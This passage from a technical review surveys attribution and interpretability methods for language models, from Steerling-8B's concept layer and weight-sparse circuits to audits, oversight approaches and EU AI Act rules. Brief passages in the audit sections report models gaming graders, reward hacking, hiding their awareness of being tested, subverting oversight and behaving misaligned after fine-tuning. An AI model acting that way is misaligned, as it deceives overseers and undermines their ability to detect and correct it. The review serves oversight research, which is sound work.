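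This definition partly answers Shanklin et al.'s complaint that "faithful" doesn't specify which changes count, because anyone who uses the definition has to name the interventions. Guide Labs adds that a model counts as inherently interpretable only if the attributed variables are part of the computation, have accurate labels, and account for a stated share of the prediction.

For input tokens, Guide Labs defines the correct score as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces the token:

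$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

This is occlusion with a familiar replacement. Computing it directly takes one extra pass through the model per token and gives scores that meet both conditions for single deletions. The scores can still miss redundant words, and a word the model can guess from its neighbors will get a low score.

However, Steerling-8B's own input attributions use Integrated Gradients, with the mask's vector as the baseline. In training, the model receives either a word's vector or the mask's vector, never a blend of the two. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are therefore inputs it was trained on, contrary to the argument in the technical report, and most of the gradients come from the blends in between. Integrated Gradients scores also normally add up to the effect of masking the whole prompt, so they need not match the effect of masking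 any one word.

Guide Labs's four interpretability metrics all concern the concept layer, so they provide no evidence about the input scores. An auditor would do better to mask words directly, because the model's training makes masking a fair test.

### The concept layer

The concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and the logits. It splits the transformer's final vector for each token, $h$, into three parts:

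$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines about 33,000 known concepts that Guide Labs labeled before training. The second, $\hat{u}$, combines about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1. With $k_i$ and $K_i$ for the activation and vector of a known concept, $u_j$ and $U_j$ for those of a discovered one, and $W_y$ for the output weights of token $y$, the logit is

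$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i \, K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j \, U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

If a sports concept has an activation of 0.9 and its vector gives 4 when multiplied by the output weights for "goal", the concept contributes 3.6 to that token's logit. If the discovered concepts contribute 1.0 and the residual 0.4, the logit is 5.0. Setting the sports activation to zero while holding the rest fixed lowers the logit by exactly 3.6. Because the formula is linear, the difference between two tokens' logits can be split up in the same way, and using this difference avoids the problem of shared shifts that softmax training creates.

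The sum is exact only because Guide Labs defines the residual as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were random. As with completeness in general, exactness does not show that the attribution is informative. That depends on how much the residual carries and whether the labels are right.

Several parts of the training are designed to make the concepts informative. One term in the loss rewards the model for detecting the known concepts. Another trains the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap in the information the two groups carry. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model learns to predict without it. In a later stage, Guide Labs limited each token to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts, so a person has at most 160 concept contributions to examine for each token.

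### How much the residual carries

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The concepts' share averages 87.6 percent for the base model, which leaves about 12 percent for the residual, and 89.3 percent for the version trained to follow instructions. This measure can understate the residual's importance because positive and negative contributions both count in full, even though they partly cancel in the logit. If the known concepts contribute 6, the discovered ones −4 and the residual 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91 percent, but the residual supplies a third of the final logit of 3. The 87.6 percent also includes the discovered concepts, which are named only after training.

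Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the researchers trained smaller models without a residual, capability fell enough that they kept it. The finished model seems able to do without the residual on many tasks, but having it during training helps.

### Whether the labels are right

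To create the labels, Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts. A second model labeled the roughly 11 billion passages of the training corpus. In a blind test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fit them. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

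That test supports the concepts' labels but doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts as labeled. To check this, Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each concept's label matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that the match is usually good but often imperfect. Guide Labs also reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUROC of 0.962.

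A concept can also carry information that its label doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. If the "sports" concept also encodes a person's gender, its score still correctly predicts the effect of changing its activation, but the label misleads the reader. Guide Labs' penalty for overlap compares only the known concepts with the rest and detects only linear relationships. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. In smaller models that classify images and text, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduced a measure of leakage by up to 97 percent, but concept detection became slightly worse on the same dataset.

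Even a perfectly labeled concept layer would explain only the last step of the model's computation. It would show, for example, that a sports concept raised the logit for "goal", but not how the transformer activated that concept.

### Changing concepts to change the text

A user can also steer the model's writing by adding a concept's vector to the model's internal states to promote the concept, or subtracting the vector to suppress it. When Guide Labs first tried this near the end of pre-training, the quality of the text fell sharply. Less frequent concepts responded badly, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers concluded that the model had never been trained with such changes, so their intervention failed the validity condition.

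They then added four short training phases in which the model learned to respond to injected concepts. Over these phases, the average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming the concept in the prompt, which was tested on the earlier version, scored 0.91 for expressing the concept and 1.59 for text quality. Steering the model with injected concepts therefore expresses the concept more strongly than prompting does, but produces noticeably worse text.

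### Attribution to training data

Steerling-8B can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble a piece of its output. In the February release, Guide Labs described this as showing which training data "drove the output", but in the technical report it claims only similarity. Showing that a passage caused an output would require estimating what the model would have written if it hadn't been trained on that passage, which Guide Labs considers intractable at this scale.

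According to the technical report, a search for similar passages is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representations, which is guaranteed when the same encoder produces both the predictions and the index. But the index of 11 billion passages contains vectors from a different model, the one that labeled the concepts, so even the similarity is indirect. A small network converts Steerling-8B's internal vectors into that model's format before the search. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage itself among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. This confirms that the index works, but it doesn't show that the retrieved passages influenced the output. Retrieval can help a user find a likely source for a claim, but it can't establish that the model learned the claim there.

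### Scaling and benchmark results

To test whether the concept layer reduces capability, Guide Labs trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. For each compute budget $C$, they estimated the lowest loss $L$ that any model size could reach. They then fitted a power law, $L = aC^{\alpha}$, to these estimates. A more negative $\alpha$ means the loss falls faster as compute grows.

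| Type of model | Exponent without concept layer | Exponent with concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The gap in loss between the concept models and ordinary models changes with compute. Guide Labs describes the effect as a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale, but the offset is in the exponent. If the exponents are taken literally, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the concept models' loss by 7 percent relative to ordinary autoregressive models and by 12 percent relative to ordinary diffusion models.

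The researchers warn that the real advantage is probably smaller or absent. The concept library has a fixed size, so it takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with 10 million, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B and less than 1 percent in a model the size of today's leading systems. This makes the smallest concept models perform worse, so the improvement as models grow looks steeper. Extending the simple power law to Steerling-8B predicted a loss of 2.25, but the measured loss was 2.72. A formula that allows the curve to flatten predicted 2.61, which was closer.

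The scaling runs therefore show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters. Measuring it would require an otherwise identical model without the concept layer. Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with older open models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times more training compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions that follow instructions.

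| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11 percent lower, roughly as the company claims. The instruction version, which most people would use, is 26 percent below the other instruction versions' average of 45.4. LLaDA is also a masked diffusion model but has no concept layer, and its base version scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B's. Some of these gaps must come from compute and data, since Guide Labs acknowledges that its pre-training data contained too little mathematics and code. The table isn't enough to determine how much comes from the concept layer.

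Guide Labs also found that all four of its interpretability metrics improved with compute, though the trend is noisy and extrapolations from the smaller models were sometimes too optimistic. An extrapolation based on compute alone put the concepts' share of Steerling-8B's predictions at 91.5 percent, but the measured share was 87.6 percent.

### Outside tests of Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. It offers Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity, and its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, supervised the research. Outsiders can test the released model, but the release does not include the training code, which makes the scaling experiments hard to repeat.

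*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tried to correct Steerling-8B's errors on clinical questions by changing its concept activations. It also tested methods for intervening in an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors. The study describes Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, but the library covers subjects from law to software, so many of them may have been irrelevant to the task. Even if changing the concepts does not correct a wrong answer, an attribution could still correctly identify the concepts behind it.

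### Sparse activations

Concept layers do not make the transformer beneath them easier to understand, but other researchers have tried to make its internal components more interpretable. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so attributing an output to that neuron explains little.

Anthropic made an early attempt in 2022 with softmax linear units, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

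$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Three neurons with inputs of 4, 1 and 1 produce outputs of about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. Keeping most of the large value while reducing the others almost to zero encourages the network to represent a concept with one strongly active neuron instead of many weakly active ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the change increased the share of neurons that respond to a single recognizable concept, without making the models worse at predicting text.

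The field nevertheless turned to sparse autoencoders, which researchers can train on a finished model. Attributions to their features aren't automatically faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared several attribution methods' scores for the features of GPT-2 Small with the effects of changing each feature. In the main test, which averaged the scores over many sentences, the correlation for importance was at most 0.28. Sentence by sentence, it averaged at most 0.41. Yet the main methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The mismatch may partly come from the setup, because the attributions explained a separate classifier trained on the features, not GPT-2's own output.

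More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If they are right, a special activation function may be less necessary than it seemed in 2022.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse rather than just the activations. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number they kept fell gradually during training, from all the weights to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

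The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. Among models with the same overall loss, those with sparse weights had circuits about 16 times smaller than those with ordinary weights.

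One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes quoted text. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting only this circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

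Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because it concerns behavior the researchers hadn't used to find the explanation.

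These circuits trace a behavior to neurons and connections, not to the words of a prompt. They show how information about a quotation mark travels through the model, but each covers one narrow task. Finding which words led to a particular answer still requires input attribution.

### Small circuits can be unfaithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes.

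In another test, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one boy and one girl. The search often found a circuit that simply chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. That rule fails when both names have the same gender, but the full model got 81 percent of those sentences right, so it must have been using some other method.

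LayerNorm contributes to the problem. Removing most components makes the final vector shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. A few components can then appear to produce an effect that many produced together in the full model. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger, though not consistently more faithful. Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training itself is at fault.

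Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25 percent.

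By the strictest measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Drori's sparse and ordinary models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and their figures were 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to explain, but most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still had no simple description.

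### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but raised the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and loss, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes this as a challenge. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model built for testing interpretability methods, has only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

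Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the need for special training is a downside, which the researchers accept because the training makes the circuits so clean. Their paper explores using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse copy only on a narrow but important set of behaviors, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than copying a whole model.

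## Capability cost and adoption by AI developers

More accurate image classifiers tend to have less faithful attributions, but how much faithfulness they lose per point of accuracy depends on their design. Several attribution-friendly changes reduce capability only slightly in small models, and developers can make some of them after training. However, researchers have tested none of these changes on models the size of today's leading systems, and there is little evidence that better attributions help an overseer catch misbehavior. Leading developers rely mostly on behavioral tests, monitoring and tools applied to standard models, and the EU AI Act does not require a different approach.

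### Accuracy and faithfulness in image classifiers

Hesse and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a lower best IDSDS. The table lists seven standard networks in order of accuracy after fine-tuning for the test. The third column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a network loses when the most important patch is missing. The last column gives only the direction of the difference, because the researchers published these comparisons as plots.

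| Network | Accuracy | Points lost without the worst patch | IDSDS compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 27.1 | Higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | 25.8 | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 22.0 | Lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 20.8 | Lower for most methods |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 21.3 | Lower still than ResNet-101 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 18.2 | Lower |

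Extra depth lowers the IDSDS, a measure of faithfulness, more than extra width does. The accuracy gains are similar, at 1.9 points for going from 50 to 152 layers and 1.6 for widening the 50-layer network. Hesse and colleagues don't explain why depth lowers faithfulness more. Perhaps errors in the gradient compound from one layer to the next, while extra neurons in the same layer operate in parallel.

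The third column suggests part of the trade-off comes from the test. The more accurate networks generally depend less on any single patch, so the effects an attribution has to rank are smaller and probably harder to tell apart. A low IDSDS may therefore reflect redundancy in the network rather than poor attributions. This can't be the whole explanation, because BagNet-33 depends even less on single patches and still has by far the highest IDSDS.

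The best attribution method also varies with the network. Grad-CAM and a close variant did best on high-scoring networks, and Integrated Gradients with a random baseline did best on low-scoring ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer is enough to explain a simple network, whereas a complex one needs a method that accounts for every layer.

The benchmark covers only eleven networks, nine of which are ResNets or variants of them. All eleven classify ImageNet photographs, and none is a language model. The training recipes for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 probably differed too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The trend holds for these networks, but it is weak evidence that a more capable model's outputs must be harder to attribute.

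### The cost of each design choice

The next table compares the designs' measured benefits and drawbacks. Drawbacks are in percentage points of ImageNet accuracy lost unless the table gives another measure. Grid scores measure localization and curvature mainly affects stability, so improvements in either are not gains in faithfulness.

| Design choice | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Largest model tested | Possible after training? |
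|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected gradient rules | Deletion score of Input×Gradient rises from 30.7 to 45.1 | None, since the model stays the same | Large vision transformers | Yes |
| Binary loss for the last layer | Grid score of layer-wise relevance propagation rises by 18 to 40 points | Less than 1 point | ResNet-50 and vision transformers | Yes, by retraining that layer |
| Masked fine-tuning | Deleting a patch or word becomes a fairer test | At most 0.7 points | ViT-B/16 and the larger RoBERTa | Yes |
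| No biases | Input×Gradient equals Integrated Gradients, and most IDSDS scores rise | 2.3 points | ResNet-50 | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| No batch normalization | IDSDS rises for every method examined | 0.3 to 1.8 points | ResNet-50 | No |
| No LayerNorm | Error of direct logit attribution falls from 49% to 0 | Loss rises by 0.01 to 0.07, with rare extreme failures | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes, by fine-tuning |
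| Softplus and weight decay | Normalized curvature falls from 271 to 70 | None on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Not tested |
| Bilinear layers | Exact decomposition of each layer | Loss rises by about 0.05 after conversion | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Small receptive fields | IDSDS of 0.797, against 0.255 | 8.5 points, but 0.8 on one medical task | BagNet-33 | Not tested |
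| B-cos layers | IDSDS of 0.314, against 0.255 | 0.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch | ViT-Large | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Adversarial training | Gradients mark only the informative block in BlockMNIST, with mixed results on photographs | 7 points for a Swin transformer, up to 25 elsewhere | Swin transformer | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Concept layer | Concepts carry 88% of a prediction by Guide Labs' measure | Small, fixed offset in Guide Labs' controlled scaling runs; at 8 billion parameters, scores are 11% below those of models with more compute | Steerling-8B | Not tested |
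| Sparse weights | Circuits are 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times more compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Only as a separate model |

B-cos layers reduce accuracy only slightly on an ordinary ResNet-50, but by several points on carefully tuned networks such as ConvNeXt and the better-trained ResNet-50 that Arya and colleagues converted. Frontier developers tune their models far more thoroughly than these networks, so the small losses in the table probably understate the losses they would see, at least at first.

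### What a frontier developer would need

A developer about to spend months on a training run needs to know that a new design won't make it fail. This can be hard to establish from small models, as the removal of LayerNorm shows. Baroni and colleagues saw the loss jump during fine-tuning, and some runs never recovered. An early version of their method worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models, and the final version still needed extensive and expensive tuning for the two largest. But the fine-tuning data needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which suggests that data won't be the obstacle at larger sizes.

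The design also has to run efficiently on existing chips. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense matrices, so zeros scattered through a matrix save them little work. This is a serious problem for weight-sparse models, but it would matter less for a small model used only for research. B-cos units also slow a network down, while bilinear layers run at least as fast as the gated layers they replace.

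There is no evidence at scale for any design in the table. The largest model in the table, Steerling-8B, was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Some open models now have trillions of parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Steerling-8B. The concept layer would make up only a tiny share of a model that large, but its effect on capability might not be small.

Developers need a reason to adopt an attribution-friendly design, even one that is stable and loses little capability. Those that care about oversight would want evidence that auditors find more problems, or explain them more accurately, with such a model than with a standard one. No study described here has made that comparison.

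### Attribution in debugging and audits

OpenAI researchers have used attribution to find the causes of misbehavior in a standard model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had begun to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They wanted to know which internal features caused the bad answers. Their sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, too many to test individually, so they used attribution to make a shortlist:

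$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The gradient $g_t$ measures how changes in the activation affect the loss on the model's answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature returned to its average. If the gradient along a feature is −0.2 and the feature is 4 above its average, the score is 0.8. A feature at its average scores 0 even if its gradient is stronger, such as −0.5, because it could have influenced the answer but was no more active than average.

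The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and kept the 100 features whose scores differed most between the good and bad answers. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model or strengthened it in a well-behaved one. They also tested a second shortlist, made by comparing activations between the two models. The first shortlist had more features that changed the behavior, and its average effect was larger. A second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result. One feature, associated with outrage and provocative language, ranked first in both experiments.

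This is good evidence that attribution can speed up debugging. However, the researchers already knew which misbehavior to look for, and strengthening a feature shows only that it can cause the behavior, not that it caused the original answers. The success also weakens the case for redesigning models, since a rough attribution from a standard model was good enough for a shortlist when the researchers tested each candidate directly.

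Another study found no benefit from interpretability tools. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behavior in language models and investigates it by editing prompts. For each behavior, CHIVE tries 5 to 15 edits and samples the model again after each one. In one case, it traced a coding error by the model Gemma to misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

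An AI agent then read the original transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of these agents predicted better than an agent that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but the transcript normally showed these already. They almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behavior, which is what an attribution is meant to show. Karvonen and colleagues did not test an attribution method, so their result is a reason to run the same test on attributions, ideally with both a standard model and an attribution-friendly one, rather than evidence that attributions fail.

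Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive evidence, and note that most case studies in the system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. The comparison with CHIVE is imperfect because system cards usually examine more sophisticated behavior, such as code written to fool a grader, and often make claims about what the model believed.

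One of the three tools, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into sentences, has done better elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes using it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Deliberate misalignment may be easier to detect than faults that arise in ordinary training, which could explain why the tool helped there but not in CHIVE.

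Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal when a model games its task. A probe can alert an overseer, but it doesn't identify what in the input led to the behavior. Ai2, a research institute that releases its training data, describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. This is closer to attribution, although it explains where a tendency came from rather than why the model gave a particular answer.

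Outside evaluators have recently gained more access to developers' models and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert oversight and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's behavioral evaluations. Neither of these two pilots centers on attribution, but it would be natural to try attribution on Apollo's question about detectable reasoning.

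Developers seem to want explanations when something goes wrong. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke repeatedly with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

### Three views on how to make models overseeable

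The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand rather than opaque models that need separate explanations. Her main reason is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. She also disputes the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as medical records.

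Guide Labs applies this view to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that methods applied after training share a structural weakness, because nothing in the training ties their explanations to the model's computation. For example, a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. But Rudin's best examples are small models, and Steerling-8B leaves most of its computation unexplained and scores below its peers. A developer in a close race would also worry about falling behind rivals that don't accept the same constraint. In Guide Labs' controlled scaling runs, the concept layer caused a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Those runs used smaller models, so a matched comparison at 8 billion parameters or more would strengthen the company's case.

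Other researchers think standard models are easier to understand than they appear. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary architectural improvements, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role when their activation is positive and one when it is negative. If this is right, developers may get more interpretable networks without trying to.

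The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the findings hold for the labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer. A more basic limitation is that a legible neuron doesn't guarantee a faithful attribution, because knowing that a neuron responds to cars doesn't show how much it contributed to a given output. Hesse and colleagues' results even suggest that legibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions, since the newer image architectures in their benchmark had lower IDSDS scores.

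Developers rely heavily on observing how their models behave. In a risk report, Anthropic lists its current mitigations as safer training environments, alignment assessments, internal monitoring and security controls. Its alignment assessments also use interpretability tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after new kinds of failure appeared during internal use. The company then built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

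Behavioral tests directly measure what overseers care about, and they work on any model. Karvonen and colleagues' results support this approach, since reading the transcript worked as well as any tool. Most deletion tests give the model unfamiliar text, but their prompt edits replace one ordinary parameter name with another, so the model needs no special training on masks. The drawback is the number of runs. At 30 responses per edit, 15 edits require 450 responses to explain one behavior, which is practical for a short answer but not for an agent that works for days. Attributions could help an auditor choose a few edits to try.

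Behavioral tests can also miss problems. OpenAI's earlier evaluations missed the failures that led to the pause. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists a model's awareness that it is being evaluated among the limits of testing only the final version. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this awareness, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. These limits are good reasons to examine a model's internals as well, but they don't by themselves favor attribution over probes or other tools.

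For now, behavioral evidence and written reasoning seem the best basis for oversight, supplemented by tools for interpreting standard models. The case for built-in interpretability is stronger where a simpler model performs almost as well, as in some medical tasks.

### Routes to adoption

The easiest changes affect only the attribution method and leave the model as it is, so they can't harm capability. A developer can hold the LayerNorm divisor constant when computing gradients, correct for products in gated layers, and explain the difference between two logits (contrastive attribution) instead of a single logit. These changes add little computation. Retraining the last layer of an image classifier with a binary loss is almost as easy. Such retraining is less suitable for language models, which normally need a softmax to choose among tokens, so contrastive attribution is more practical for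 them.

Converting a trained model through fine-tuning costs more but preserves most of the investment in it. B-cos networks are a promising example. Arya and colleagues found that the converted networks' attribution maps resembled those of fully trained B-cos networks after only one epoch. Accuracy took longer to recover, and a few large vision transformers never matched the accuracy of those trained from scratch. Masked fine-tuning is probably the best method to try first on a large language model, since it didn't lower the performance of smaller text classifiers and it makes tests that remove words to measure their effect more reliable.

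Any conversion also changes the model. The developer would have to repeat its safety tests, because fine-tuning could alter behavior it had already tested. It would also have to deploy the converted version, because the attributions would describe that version and not the original.

A developer can train a separate, attributable companion model to imitate the main one without reducing the deployed system's capabilities. OpenAI did this on a small scale with weight-sparse models and bridges. An auditor can use the companion to form hypotheses and then check them on the deployed model. This has worked for simple image classifiers, where patches that misled a BagNet also affected a ResNet-50. The main danger is that the companion may learn the same behavior for a different reason, or fail to learn the rare misbehavior that matters most.

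Full redesign offers the strongest guarantees, because the developer can build the parts that outputs are attributed to into the computation and train the model for the interventions auditors will use. But the developer must commit to the design before anyone knows how capable the model will be. A developer could reduce that risk by first training two moderately sized models, identical except that one uses the new design, and giving both to auditors who don't know what is wrong with them. This would measure both the loss in capability and how much the design helps auditors.

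### What laws and safety frameworks require

The EU AI Act's rules closest to attribution cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not all of these rules apply yet. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any technical means of explaining the output. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. The Act also uses "transparency" for duties unrelated to attribution, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and marking synthetic content.

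Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution could help an organization provide that explanation, but the Act doesn't require any particular method or set a standard for how faithful an attribution must be to the model. A plausible heatmap that misrepresents the model might therefore go unchallenged unless someone tested it.

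The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to frontier developers. They require developers to document the model's architecture and key design choices, among other things. If a model poses systemic risks, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers must explain their design choices to regulators on request, but they don't have to choose a design that makes individual outputs explainable. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it also lets them choose the model's design.

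Proposals for outside scrutiny take a similar approach. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They could examine attributions when assessing alignment, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it.

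A rule requiring attributions would be more useful if it named the interventions whose effects the scores must predict and had an outside evaluator check those predictions on the deployed model. The evaluator would also need tests that developers couldn't see in advance, since researchers can already train attributions to score well on a known test. Without such checks, the rule would do little good, because developers could comply with whichever attribution maps looked most convincing.
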